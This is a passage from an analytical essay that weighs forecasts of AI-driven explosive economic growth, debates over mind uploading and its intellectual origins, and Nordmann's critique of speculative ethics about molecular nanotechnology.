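Output can't be infinite, so at some point the equation must stop describing the economy. Roodman names three simplifications in it. It treats discovery and investment as continuous and instantaneous, although inventions take time to spread. It fixes how people divide their income between consumption and investment, though they would surely change this in an economy that doubled every month. It ignores the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses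 up, the simulated economy took off, exhausted the stock and collapsed to almost nothing. He therefore takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash.

Critics are right that infinite output is absurd, but this shows only that the equation must fail by year 67, when output would become infinite. In the table above, growth reaches 30 per cent a year while output is still finite, at 100 times today's level. To rule out that growth, critics have to show that the equation fails before year 60.

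### Davidson and the broken feedback loop

Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked why growth had accelerated and why it had stopped accelerating. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30 per cent a year. Roodman's model puts the first such year at 2043, with an 80 per cent range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson did not accept this forecast because he thought the mechanism behind the earlier acceleration no longer worked.

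That mechanism starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. If the world doubles its workers, factories and skills, it can build a copy of every workplace and double its output. If it also doubles its technology, each workplace becomes twice as productive and output quadruples. In an example from Roodman, every input starts at 1 unit and output is 1. Over a generation, investment adds 1 unit to each input, which doubles them all and raises output to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples each input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because a larger output allows more investment in everything that produces it, including people.

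In rich countries, higher output stopped leading to more workers and inventors around 1880, because families had fewer children as they became richer. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. Davidson argues that the old trend does not apply to the present economy and that extrapolating it to 2047 is a mistake. But if AI systems could do the work of people, higher output could again lead to more workers, and the old feedback loop would resume.

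He put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 per cent. This combines a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth would follow. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as population growth slows. AI progress since 2021 is a reason to raise the estimate that such AI arrives in time, but it has little bearing on whether explosive growth would follow. Even for someone certain that such AI is coming, his numbers imply only a chance of more than one in three of explosive growth.

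Economists were far more doubtful. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and had not mentioned AI. Davidson answers the objection that 30 per cent growth is far outside anything on record by noting that the same objection would have ruled out growth of 0.3 per cent before 1400 and of 3 per cent before 1900. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls such growth impossible, but two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third.

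### The quality of the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) challenged the data behind the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginnings of farming. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating before the centuries around the industrial revolution. A single transition from slow to fast growth fitted the evidence at least as well as Kremer's account.

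Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all relied, directly or through De Long, on the same 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, so they do not provide three independent pieces of evidence. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their early figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman tested how much errors might matter by shifting all the ancient figures together. Lowering them moved his date to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. Garfinkel worries most about errors that differ between dates, which this test does not cover. If the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the one for 1500 is right, growth between them will look faster than it was. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the point with Garfinkel, accepted that correcting an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration between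 those dates.

Christiano argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a smooth acceleration is still the simplest hypothesis once the bad data are excluded. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same, and that crops from the Americas had given population a one-off boost in that period. He also thought that farming and industrial societies differ too much in their energy sources, transport, education and use of science for one equation to describe both.

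In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that the essay mostly tests whether b equals 1, as Kremer had found, when any b above 0 leads to infinity. The objection is correct, but the early data do not establish that b is above 0. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700, the plausible range for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both 0, meaning plain exponential growth, and values close to Roodman's.

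Some evidence for Kremer's mechanism does not depend on these growth rates. Davidson reports that Kremer compared five regions long isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BC exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. But Eurasia, for example, had more domesticable plants and animals than Australia, which could explain both its larger population and its better technology.

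Garfinkel's objection removes most of the support that ancient history seemed to give to a smooth growth curve, and with it any basis for using that curve to predict when explosive growth will occur. It does not show that growth will stay as it is. Holden Karnofsky points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that if industry was a new mode of growth rather than part of a trend, we still have to ask whether another mode could follow. That question leads back to Hanson's argument, and its answer depends on what could produce a new mode.

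### Ideas that get harder to find

The strongest modern evidence against acceleration comes from data on research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measures this as the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers. In the United States it halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to keep growth constant. The philosopher David Thorstad uses such findings in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue against Good's intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come faster. Thorstad argues that an AI working on its own design would also run out of easy improvements.

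Davidson replies that his models already include this effect. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers can grow faster than ideas get harder to find, and AI researchers don't need twenty years of upbringing and schooling. However, a single increase in their number would produce only a burst of growth that fades. Suppose AI multiplies the number of researchers by four while research productivity halves. Technology then advances twice as fast, but this also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so the next halving comes after six or seven years instead of thirteen. To sustain an acceleration, the number of researchers has to keep growing at a rising rate. Davidson argues that it would, because better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more AI researchers.

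Bloom and colleagues' finding does not refute the forecast, because it describes an economy in which only people do research. But it shows that the forecast depends on every part of the feedback loop working. AI already does a growing share of AI research, but it would also have to speed up research in general and the production of the chips, power stations and laboratories that research uses. If one essential task stays slow, it can hold back everything else. Davidson thought it less than 50 per cent likely that such a bottleneck would keep growth below 30 per cent, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

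The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a related objection to Davidson's models and to those of the economic modellers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Once AI replaces all human labour in these models, output depends only on inputs that investment can increase, and the path of growth depends on one exponent, α. If α is slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually stabilises, but if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. The think tank concludes that explosive growth follows trivially from how the modellers set up their equations.

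The criticism is partly right. A forecast that changes completely when α moves from 0.99 to 1.01 is only as reliable as the evidence for α, and nobody has yet observed an economy run by AI. But as Roodman and Davidson both point out, the usual expectation of steady growth requires α to be exactly 1, unless something outside the model, such as population, keeps growth going. Economists have good data on steady growth over the past 150 years but no agreed explanation of why it should continue.

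### Nordhaus's tests and the economy of 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looks for signs of acceleration in current statistics. He explains that cheaper computing does not by itself speed up the whole economy, because information can't replace some goods, such as food. The effect depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. If it replaces them easily, spending and production shift towards the fast-improving sector and growth rises, perhaps very steeply. Otherwise, the slow sectors come to dominate, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference.

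Nordhaus derived seven tests from this idea and applied them to American data. Five were negative. For instance, growth in productivity and wages was not speeding up, and the price of capital goods was not falling faster relative to wages. The two positive results were that capital's share of national income was rising and that information technology, including software and research, made up a growing share of the capital stock. Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year, which in his model begins when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the rate of increase since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test implied a date more than a century away.

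Some technologists say that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital products. Nordhaus answered that consumers' purchases of information technology were only about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He wrote that underestimating productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year would produce an error of 0.025 points for the whole economy, but the correct figure is 0.25 points. An error of that size is enough to matter in a debate about a slowdown, but far too small to hide explosive growth.

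Davidson, responding to the 2021 journal version, accepted the results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years, but thought they had little bearing on later decades. This distinction seems sensible. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so a technology can be important long before it shows up in such tests. But the tests are evidence against Roodman's median estimate of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth.

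The latest American figures look much the same. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the building of AI infrastructure. Such growth is fast for a rich country, but a data centre adds to investment when a company builds it, whether or not its AI later makes anyone more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the result of Nordhaus's productivity test is still negative.

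The division of income may point the other way. The International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026), reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, which would make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. The rest includes taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed, so it does not all go to capital. Workers' share would be expected to fall if machines were replacing labour, but it can also fall for other reasons. Nordhaus warned in 2015 that economists did not understand the earlier rise in capital's share well enough to attribute it to information technology, and that housing and measurement errors might account for much of it.

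## Mind uploading, superintelligence and the objection from origins

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that machines can do the work of human minds. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went further in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and predicted that human minds could move into machines, an idea now called mind uploading. Some of his critics focus more on where the idea came from than on whether it would work. They have traced it to a definition of information from the 1940s, to Christian hopes of an afterlife, and to eugenics.

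### Moravec's robot surgeon

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the operation step by step. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain, measures the top layer of tissue and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to let the program briefly take over from the tissue, and should feel no difference. The surgeon then connects the program permanently, removes the cells and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

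Moravec proposed uploading as an answer to superintelligence. He was sure machines would overtake people, and he disliked the prospect of a long life spent listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not let people keep up, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second while computer components already switched billions of times. An uploaded mind could think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies and be transmitted by laser.

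Moravec based his estimate of the required computing power on the retina, the best understood large part of the nervous system. Each of the million fibres that leave the retina carries about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program of the time needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. The retina's processing is therefore equivalent to a billion instructions a second, about the speed of the fastest supercomputer then on sale. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach the target in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer would reach it in forty, in the late 2020s.

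Moravec's estimate has more bearing on superintelligence than on uploading. A computer-vision program does the retina's job without copying anyone's retina, and a machine could likewise match human abilities without copying a brain. Uploading, however, requires a program that reproduces one particular brain. The estimate leaves out the work of measuring that brain and the computation needed to simulate its individual cells.

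Uploading also requires the copy to be the same person as the patient. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* contrasts "body identity", the view that a person is a particular body, with "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever material carries it. On the first view, a machine that destroys the body while copying it kills the person. Moravec prefers the second view. He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it. He thinks that nobody dies if a machine makes two copies of someone and immediately destroys one, but that copies who have lived apart for a year are two people, and destroying either is murder.

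Unlike a message, a person has a future of her own to lose, so a patient about to be uploaded wants to know whether she will be the one who wakes up. Asking the copy afterwards wouldn't settle this, because a copy with all her memories would say that she had woken up whether or not it was true.

### Shannon, MacKay and the Macy conferences

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999), a literary scholar who also has degrees in chemistry, recalls that Moravec's dream struck her as a nightmare. She wanted to know how an intelligent man could believe that a mind could leave its body and stay the same. She found much of the answer in the Macy conferences of the 1940s and early 1950s, where mathematicians, engineers, neurologists and social scientists met to develop cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines.

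They needed a definition of information, and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had one that ignored meaning. Hayles explains it with a race of 32 horses, in which a gambler wants to tell a bookmaker, in code, to bet on number 3. The bookmaker asks whether the number is between 1 and 16, then between 1 and 8, then 1 and 4, then 1 and 2. Each answer halves the possibilities, and a fifth answer leaves only horse 3, so the message carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits. When the options are not equally likely, an option with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If half of all customers bet on the favourite, that bet carries one bit, while a bet on an outsider chosen by one customer in 1,024 carries ten.

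This formula does not depend on what a message means or who receives it. Donald MacKay, a British researcher, wanted a definition that did. "It's raining" is news to someone in a windowless office but not to someone standing in the downpour, so MacKay proposed measuring information by how much a message changes the receiver's mind. Nobody could measure such changes at the time. Anyone who observed the receiver's mind would also be changed, which another observer would have to measure, and so on. Shannon's definition gave the same number in every setting, so American engineers adopted it.

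Hayles thinks Shannon made a sensible choice for engineering, and notes that he warned colleagues against stretching the theory beyond communication channels. She criticizes those who came to imagine information as something that can flow unchanged from one material to another. She writes, "The theory decontextualizes information; Moravec decontextualizes the theory." On her account, treating information as separate from bodies was neither arbitrary nor inevitable.

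This is persuasive as history, and Hayles is right that Shannon's theory gives uploading no support. An engineer could use it to calculate how many bits a description of a brain would fill, but not to determine whether a computer running that description would be conscious. In these two essays, however, Moravec argues from the gradual replacement of brain tissue, and a reader could follow the argument without knowing any information theory. MacKay's definition would not have ruled out uploading either. If a program responded to every message exactly as the patient's brain had, an observer using MacKay's method would presumably find the same changes in both.

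Hayles also insists that information always needs a physical medium. Moravec can agree, because his uploaded patient has a computer and a new body. To refute him, Hayles would have to show that a mind needs a biological body, and she cannot show that from the history of cybernetics. Moravec also did not expect uploaded minds to stay the same for long. He thought people would rewrite their own programs to postpone boredom, and would eventually exchange so many memories that individual identity lost its present meaning.

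Hayles uses "posthuman" to mean a way of thinking about the self, so a person with no implants can count as posthuman. She does not reject this way of thinking altogether, but wants a version that accepts death and the body as conditions of human life.

### Religious and eugenic origins

The historian David Noble looked much further back than the Macy conferences. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argued that many Western Christians since the Middle Ages had seen the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost, and that this hope survived in modern work on space flight, genetic engineering and AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both he found people who felt out of place in the present world and expected to enter a new one in perfected bodies.

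Moravec's wording fits this account. He calls the operation "transmigration" and the life that follows it an "afterlife". He also admits that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", because a mind that can be copied has an identity apart from any one machine. Still, the resemblance does not prove descent, since anyone who wants to escape death has to imagine some way for a person to outlast the body, and that wish could produce similar stories independently.

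In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many people in AI treat AGI as an unquestioned goal. They answer that the values behind it are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Their acronym covers seven movements. Transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism all look forward to technology transforming humanity or filling the universe with minds. Rationalism is a mostly online movement to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give priority to the far future.

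The link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society. An article in the online magazine Seen and Unseen credits him with coining "transhumanism" in 1951 and quotes his 1962 warning that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that the human stock was deteriorating. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres distinguish a first wave of eugenics, in which governments and reformers tried to control who had children, from a second, whose advocates hope to improve people through genetic engineering and related technologies. Globaia, in another summary, stresses that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies.

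Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and they urge researchers to build AI for defined tasks. The strength of this argument does not depend on Huxley's connection to eugenics.

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Silicon Valley's hopes of superintelligence, immortality and space settlement combine poor science with a faith in technological salvation that suits the billionaires who hold it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, trace today's AI debates to the science fiction of the 1990s. The political theorist Apolline Taillandier studies transhumanism as a changing body of political thought. Each of these histories may be partly right, but each explains less as more causes are added.

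### When the origin of a belief matters

Critics who argue from origins seldom spell out the steps. A complete version would run as follows:

1. People believe that uploading or superintelligence is coming because of some cause, such as a longing for immortality.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. These people have no other good evidence for the belief.
4. Their belief is therefore unjustified.

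Historians usually concentrate on step 1. A critic who draws the conclusion from that step alone commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Johannes Kepler looked for mathematical order in the planets partly because he believed that God had put it there. Astronomers accept his laws because they fit the observations, so his theology does not count against them.

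Even the complete argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief can be true. Suppose someone thinks uploading is more likely after a famous roboticist predicts it, then learns that he longs for immortality and would have predicted it whether or not it was likely. She should return to her earlier estimate but go no lower, because his longing is not evidence against uploading. If he then shows her a working emulation of a mouse brain, she should raise her estimate again, because whether the emulation works does not depend on his motives.

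Moravec uses an argument from origins himself. Many people would be afraid to die even if they knew a recent backup existed, and he dismisses this fear as an "evolutionary hangover" from a past in which everyone had only one copy. But the fear might be reasonable even though evolution produced it. Moravec has to show that the copy is the same person, just as his critics have to show that his forecast lacks evidence.

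### Could a program have a mind?

Functionalism is the main philosophical reason for thinking that uploading could work. Functionalists hold that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and leads to distress and avoidance, so an octopus or a machine could feel it without a human brain. If this is right, a program with the same organisation as a brain would also have a mind. In Moravec's operation, the surgeon replaces each layer of the brain without changing the signals it sends, so the patient goes on reporting that all is well. A functionalist can ask anyone who thinks the mind is lost at which layer it disappeared.

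John Searle gave the best-known reply. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are fluent, yet the man understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The same argument could apply to Moravec's patient, because a program without any experience would also report that all was well. Functionalists and their opponents expect the same behaviour from the upload, so observing it cannot settle their dispute.

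The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) described Searle's thought experiment as something of a historical curiosity and said it was widely acknowledged that "strong" AI, the attempt to create human-like intelligence, had failed. The performance of current AI systems has made this verdict out of date. Searle's question of whether machines understand remains open, because he never claimed that they would perform badly.

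In 1947 Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist in the Macy group, raised a related difficulty in a letter to Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who chaired the group's conferences and had helped devise a simple mathematical model of the neuron. Teuber wrote that a robot might do everything a nervous system does without using the same methods. McCulloch replied that his theory was general enough to fit both robots and people, but conceded that it therefore could not show that they worked by the same mechanism. Hayles uses the exchange to show how easily researchers moved from a simple model to conclusions about a complex living brain.

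Teuber's point does not weaken forecasts of superintelligence, since a machine can outperform people by methods of its own. But it is crucial for uploading, because a program that only imitated a patient's conversation would leave out whatever else went on in her brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* makes the same distinction between imitating a brain's behaviour and emulating the neural system that produces it.

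### The state of brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) assesses twenty years of progress. Its short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Moravec's charts of computing costs are therefore little help in judging what is now holding the field back.

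One kind of data is the connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. According to the summary, mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986, and the cost is heading towards $1 by about 2030. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at that price the map would cost about $86 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to check the neuron tracing would add $7–21 billion. Since checking accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total, software that traced neurons reliably would make the map far cheaper.

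Emulating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave as well as how they are connected. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into scanning a brain and "functionalization", which means working out how the scanned parts behave. Functionalization requires recordings of neurons in action, and researchers have come close to recording a whole brain only in animals as small as the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, an announcement of the same research, describes a widening gap between the connectomes scientists can reconstruct and the activity they can record. It recommends concentrating on animals with fewer than a million neurons. It also proposes to judge emulations by how well they predict neural activity, how they respond to disturbances, and how they behave in a body, which brings Hayles's concern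 with the body into the test.

These results support the idea that scientists could one day copy the workings of a brain, but they don't support Moravec's timetable. Electron microscopes image thin slices of dead tissue, but the surgeon in Moravec's scenario measures a living human brain as it works, which nobody has come close to doing.

### Hughes and Ćirković answer the critics

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a longtime defender of left-wing transhumanism, responded to early versions of the TESCREAL thesis. They objected that the acronym lumps together movements with different politics and ignores a long tradition of progressives who also hoped that technology would transform human life. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such hopes belong only to reactionaries or billionaires. It is weaker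 against the charge of eugenic ancestry, because many British socialists of the early twentieth century supported eugenics too.

Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who fear that it will destroy humanity have common origins. This may explain why both groups take superintelligence seriously, but it cannot establish which group is right, or whether both are wrong.

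In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) reviews Becker's book together with *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) by the critic Adam Kirsch. Kirsch pairs transhumanists with radical environmentalists because both imagine a world without us. Ćirković replies that new forms of life need not replace old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. These cases show that coexistence is possible, but other newcomers have driven older species extinct, and humans have done so many times. To estimate the danger from superintelligence, Ćirković would need a reason to think it would resemble the harmless newcomers.

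Ćirković is much harsher on Becker, whom he accuses of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. Those positions would conflict if Becker feared superintelligence itself, but none of the passages that Ćirković quotes expresses that fear. A person can consistently expect a project to fail and want to restrain it, because the attempt may waste money or concentrate power. Ćirković makes the same mistake about space travel. He sees a contradiction between saying that people will never leave Earth and warning that the effort will drain resources from better causes, but failed projects also use up resources.

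Ćirković also argues from origins. He attributes Becker's views to socialist ideology and mentions that Becker received a grant from a billionaire's foundation. Neither point bears on whether Becker is right about Mars or machine intelligence. However, Ćirković seems willing to concede transhumanism's religious history, since he complains that Kirsch quotes St Paul's "and we shall be changed" without treating it as one of the movement's cultural roots. A transhumanist can accept such roots and still ask what is wrong with the forecast.

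### Feasibility, desirability and inevitability

The objection from origins is weakest against the claim that superintelligence is feasible. AI systems' results on tests that people also take are evidence of progress, and they would be the same whatever religious hopes the engineers held. Step 3 of the argument is therefore false, although critics can still discount forecasters who offer only their confidence. The objection is stronger against predicted dates for uploading, because the data on brains do not yet support any. It is strongest against the belief that a person would survive being uploaded. No experiment can test this belief, so people who hold it have to rely on intuitions about identity, which a strong wish not to die could easily shape.

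Whether these futures are desirable is a different question, because there is no benchmark for what is worth wanting. People who rank intelligence above everything else have a reason to reconsider if they learn that they took this ranking from eugenicists. But critics still have to say what made eugenics wrong and show that the same fault is present now. California sterilised more than 20,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Voluntary uploading would share eugenicists' ambition to improve human beings but would not involve that coercion, though it might still lead people to treat those who stayed biological as inferior. Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the systems it builds harm marginalised groups. If they are right, that harm is a serious objection whatever the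 movement's origins.

Histories of origins are most useful against claims of inevitability, such as Moravec's "annoying certainty" that machines will overtake us in every area. In *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of Hayles's book, Murphy concludes from the book that disembodiment is only one avenue open to the posthuman. Uploading still depends heavily on the choices of a few people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they think one person's arrival or departure can alter the course of the field.

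Far more people and money are behind the race to superintelligence. Gebru and Torres may be right that particular ideologies made AGI a goal, in which case researchers could have chosen another. But Vinge's argument from competition does not depend on why anyone first wanted such machines. A company with no interest in immortality or eugenics may build them because it expects a profit or fears that a rival will build them. To show that people can still choose differently, critics have to explain how competitors could be persuaded or compelled to stop.

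## Molecular nanotechnology and the case against speculative ethics

Moravec's robot surgeon needed instruments small enough to work on the cells of a living brain. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler had already described how people might make such instruments. The book popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, in which machines build objects by placing molecules one at a time. By the early 2000s the idea had attracted so much ethical debate that Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, objected to the debate itself. He argued that ethicists who discussed such remote futures made them seem more likely than the evidence allowed and neglected technologies that already existed, but he did not try to prove the forecasts false.

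### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler's basic machine, the assembler, would hold reactive molecules in exact positions until they bonded, and so could build almost any stable structure. He took living cells as proof that molecular machines can work, since cells already build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order.

An assembler could also build another assembler. In Drexler's example, a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy does the same. After ten hours, the machines have doubled 36 times, so one machine has become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Drexler expected assemblers to make goods very cheaply and to repair human cells. He also warned that runaway copying could destroy life on Earth, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo".

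Other writers soon expected nanotechnology to remake people. *No Future for Nanotechnology?* mentions Kurzweil's efforts to stay alive until nanotechnology could make him immortal. A January 2006 Guardian article predicted that within 30 years people with a life expectancy of 110 would routinely use brain implants and memory enhancements. It called this the most conservative of a range of scenarios.

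### How "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) analyses a type of conditional sentence he found throughout this debate. An example is the claim that if molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. This moves from a possible future to a need for action now. A reader who accepts the conditional still has no reason to act until someone shows that the first half is likely. Nordmann calls the omission of this step "foreshortening the conditional".

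Nordmann's most extreme example concerns ageing. If doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder, which Nordmann thinks is a legitimate question. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. In a 2008 reply, the philosopher Rebecca Roache pointed out that he does not attribute this version to anyone, so it shows where such reasoning could lead, not what his opponents had said.

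Forecasters often drop the "if" by extending a trend. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through a computer. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, at "a similar rate of progress" they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. But the date depends on what a similar rate means. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words, or roughly 7,200 bits, a minute. The devices would reach that speed in 2013 if their speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but if it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would be only about 170 bits a minute in 2020.

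In 2023, two research teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's forecast was too optimistic but not absurd. Nordmann had warned against confusing devices that patients learn to control with machines that read thoughts, and the warning still applies because these implants decode the signals for attempted speech.

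Nordmann also objects when forecasters shift the burden of proof. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had argued that many people oppose cognitive enhancement only because they favour whatever exists. Under their test, anyone who rejects both raising and lowering human intelligence has to explain why the present level is the best. Nordmann compares this with global warming, where those who raised the alarm had to produce evidence that the trend was real. He is right that forecasters must provide evidence. But Bostrom and Ord were asking whether enhancement would be good, and a person can answer that question without believing enhancement is coming.

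Finally, Nordmann argues that much of the debate makes no sense. He says we can imagine playing the piano like Glenn Gould but not a better human species, because we have no vantage point from which to judge whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi. Enhancement enthusiasts therefore treat a person as a list of functions, like strength, speed and lifespan, and ask for more of each. This is a fair criticism of grand talk about a superior humanity, but it is weaker against particular changes, such as slower ageing, that people can want for ordinary reasons.

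### Tools for limited people

Nordmann argues, partly from history, that technology has always adapted the world to people with limited bodies and minds, and has never removed those limits. A lever lets a weak person move a heavy object, and a railway carries slow bodies quickly, but the person remains weak or slow. The kind of enhancement its advocates imagined would be new.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport as attempts "to transcend our nature", which would make enhancement the next step in an old tradition. Nordmann replies that farmers and plumbers made the world more manageable for people as they were, while also creating new dependencies.

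Nordmann's reply removes the historical support Caplan wanted, but Nordmann's own generalisation is hard to test. A vaccine changes the immune system rather than the world around the patient, yet Nordmann still counts it as a tool that helps vulnerable people get further with limited means. If he can classify every counterexample this way, nothing in the historical record could ever count as an enhancement. He partly concedes this in a footnote that restricts the claim to technology "known to and understood by me".

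The generalisation also has little bearing on Drexler's main forecast. An assembler that made cheap goods would adapt the world to human needs, as a plough does, and it is for chemists to judge whether anyone can build one.

### Scarce attention

Nordmann calls ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people should not squander on incredible futures. His main example of a neglected technology is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. While ethicists were discussing machines that might one day read minds, this treatment was already helping patients with tremors and severe depression, and it could also alter their moods.

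In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) extended the argument. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought a new gap had opened, because most of this work was too futuristic. They also saw that promoters of the boldest visions were the first to call for ethical debate because philosophers who discuss a technology's dangers lend credibility to claims about its power.

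Nordmann and Rip's examples show what closer attention to the science would involve. Ethicists worried that new medical sensors would detect diseases that nobody could treat. But doctors often did not know how the sensors' measurements related to a disease, and without that knowledge more data do not improve a diagnosis. Few ethicists studied remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip wanted scientists, press offices and journalists to answer for the promises they made, and ethicists to study particular nanotechnologies instead of a coming industrial revolution.

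### Roache's reply

Roache answered that ethicists could not avoid speculation without giving up much of their work. New research always has uncertain results, so a rule against discussing uncertain results would leave scientists without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. She considered the worry about speculation a distraction. In her view ethicists, like scientists, should put their effort where it does the most good, and that may include studying events that will probably never happen.

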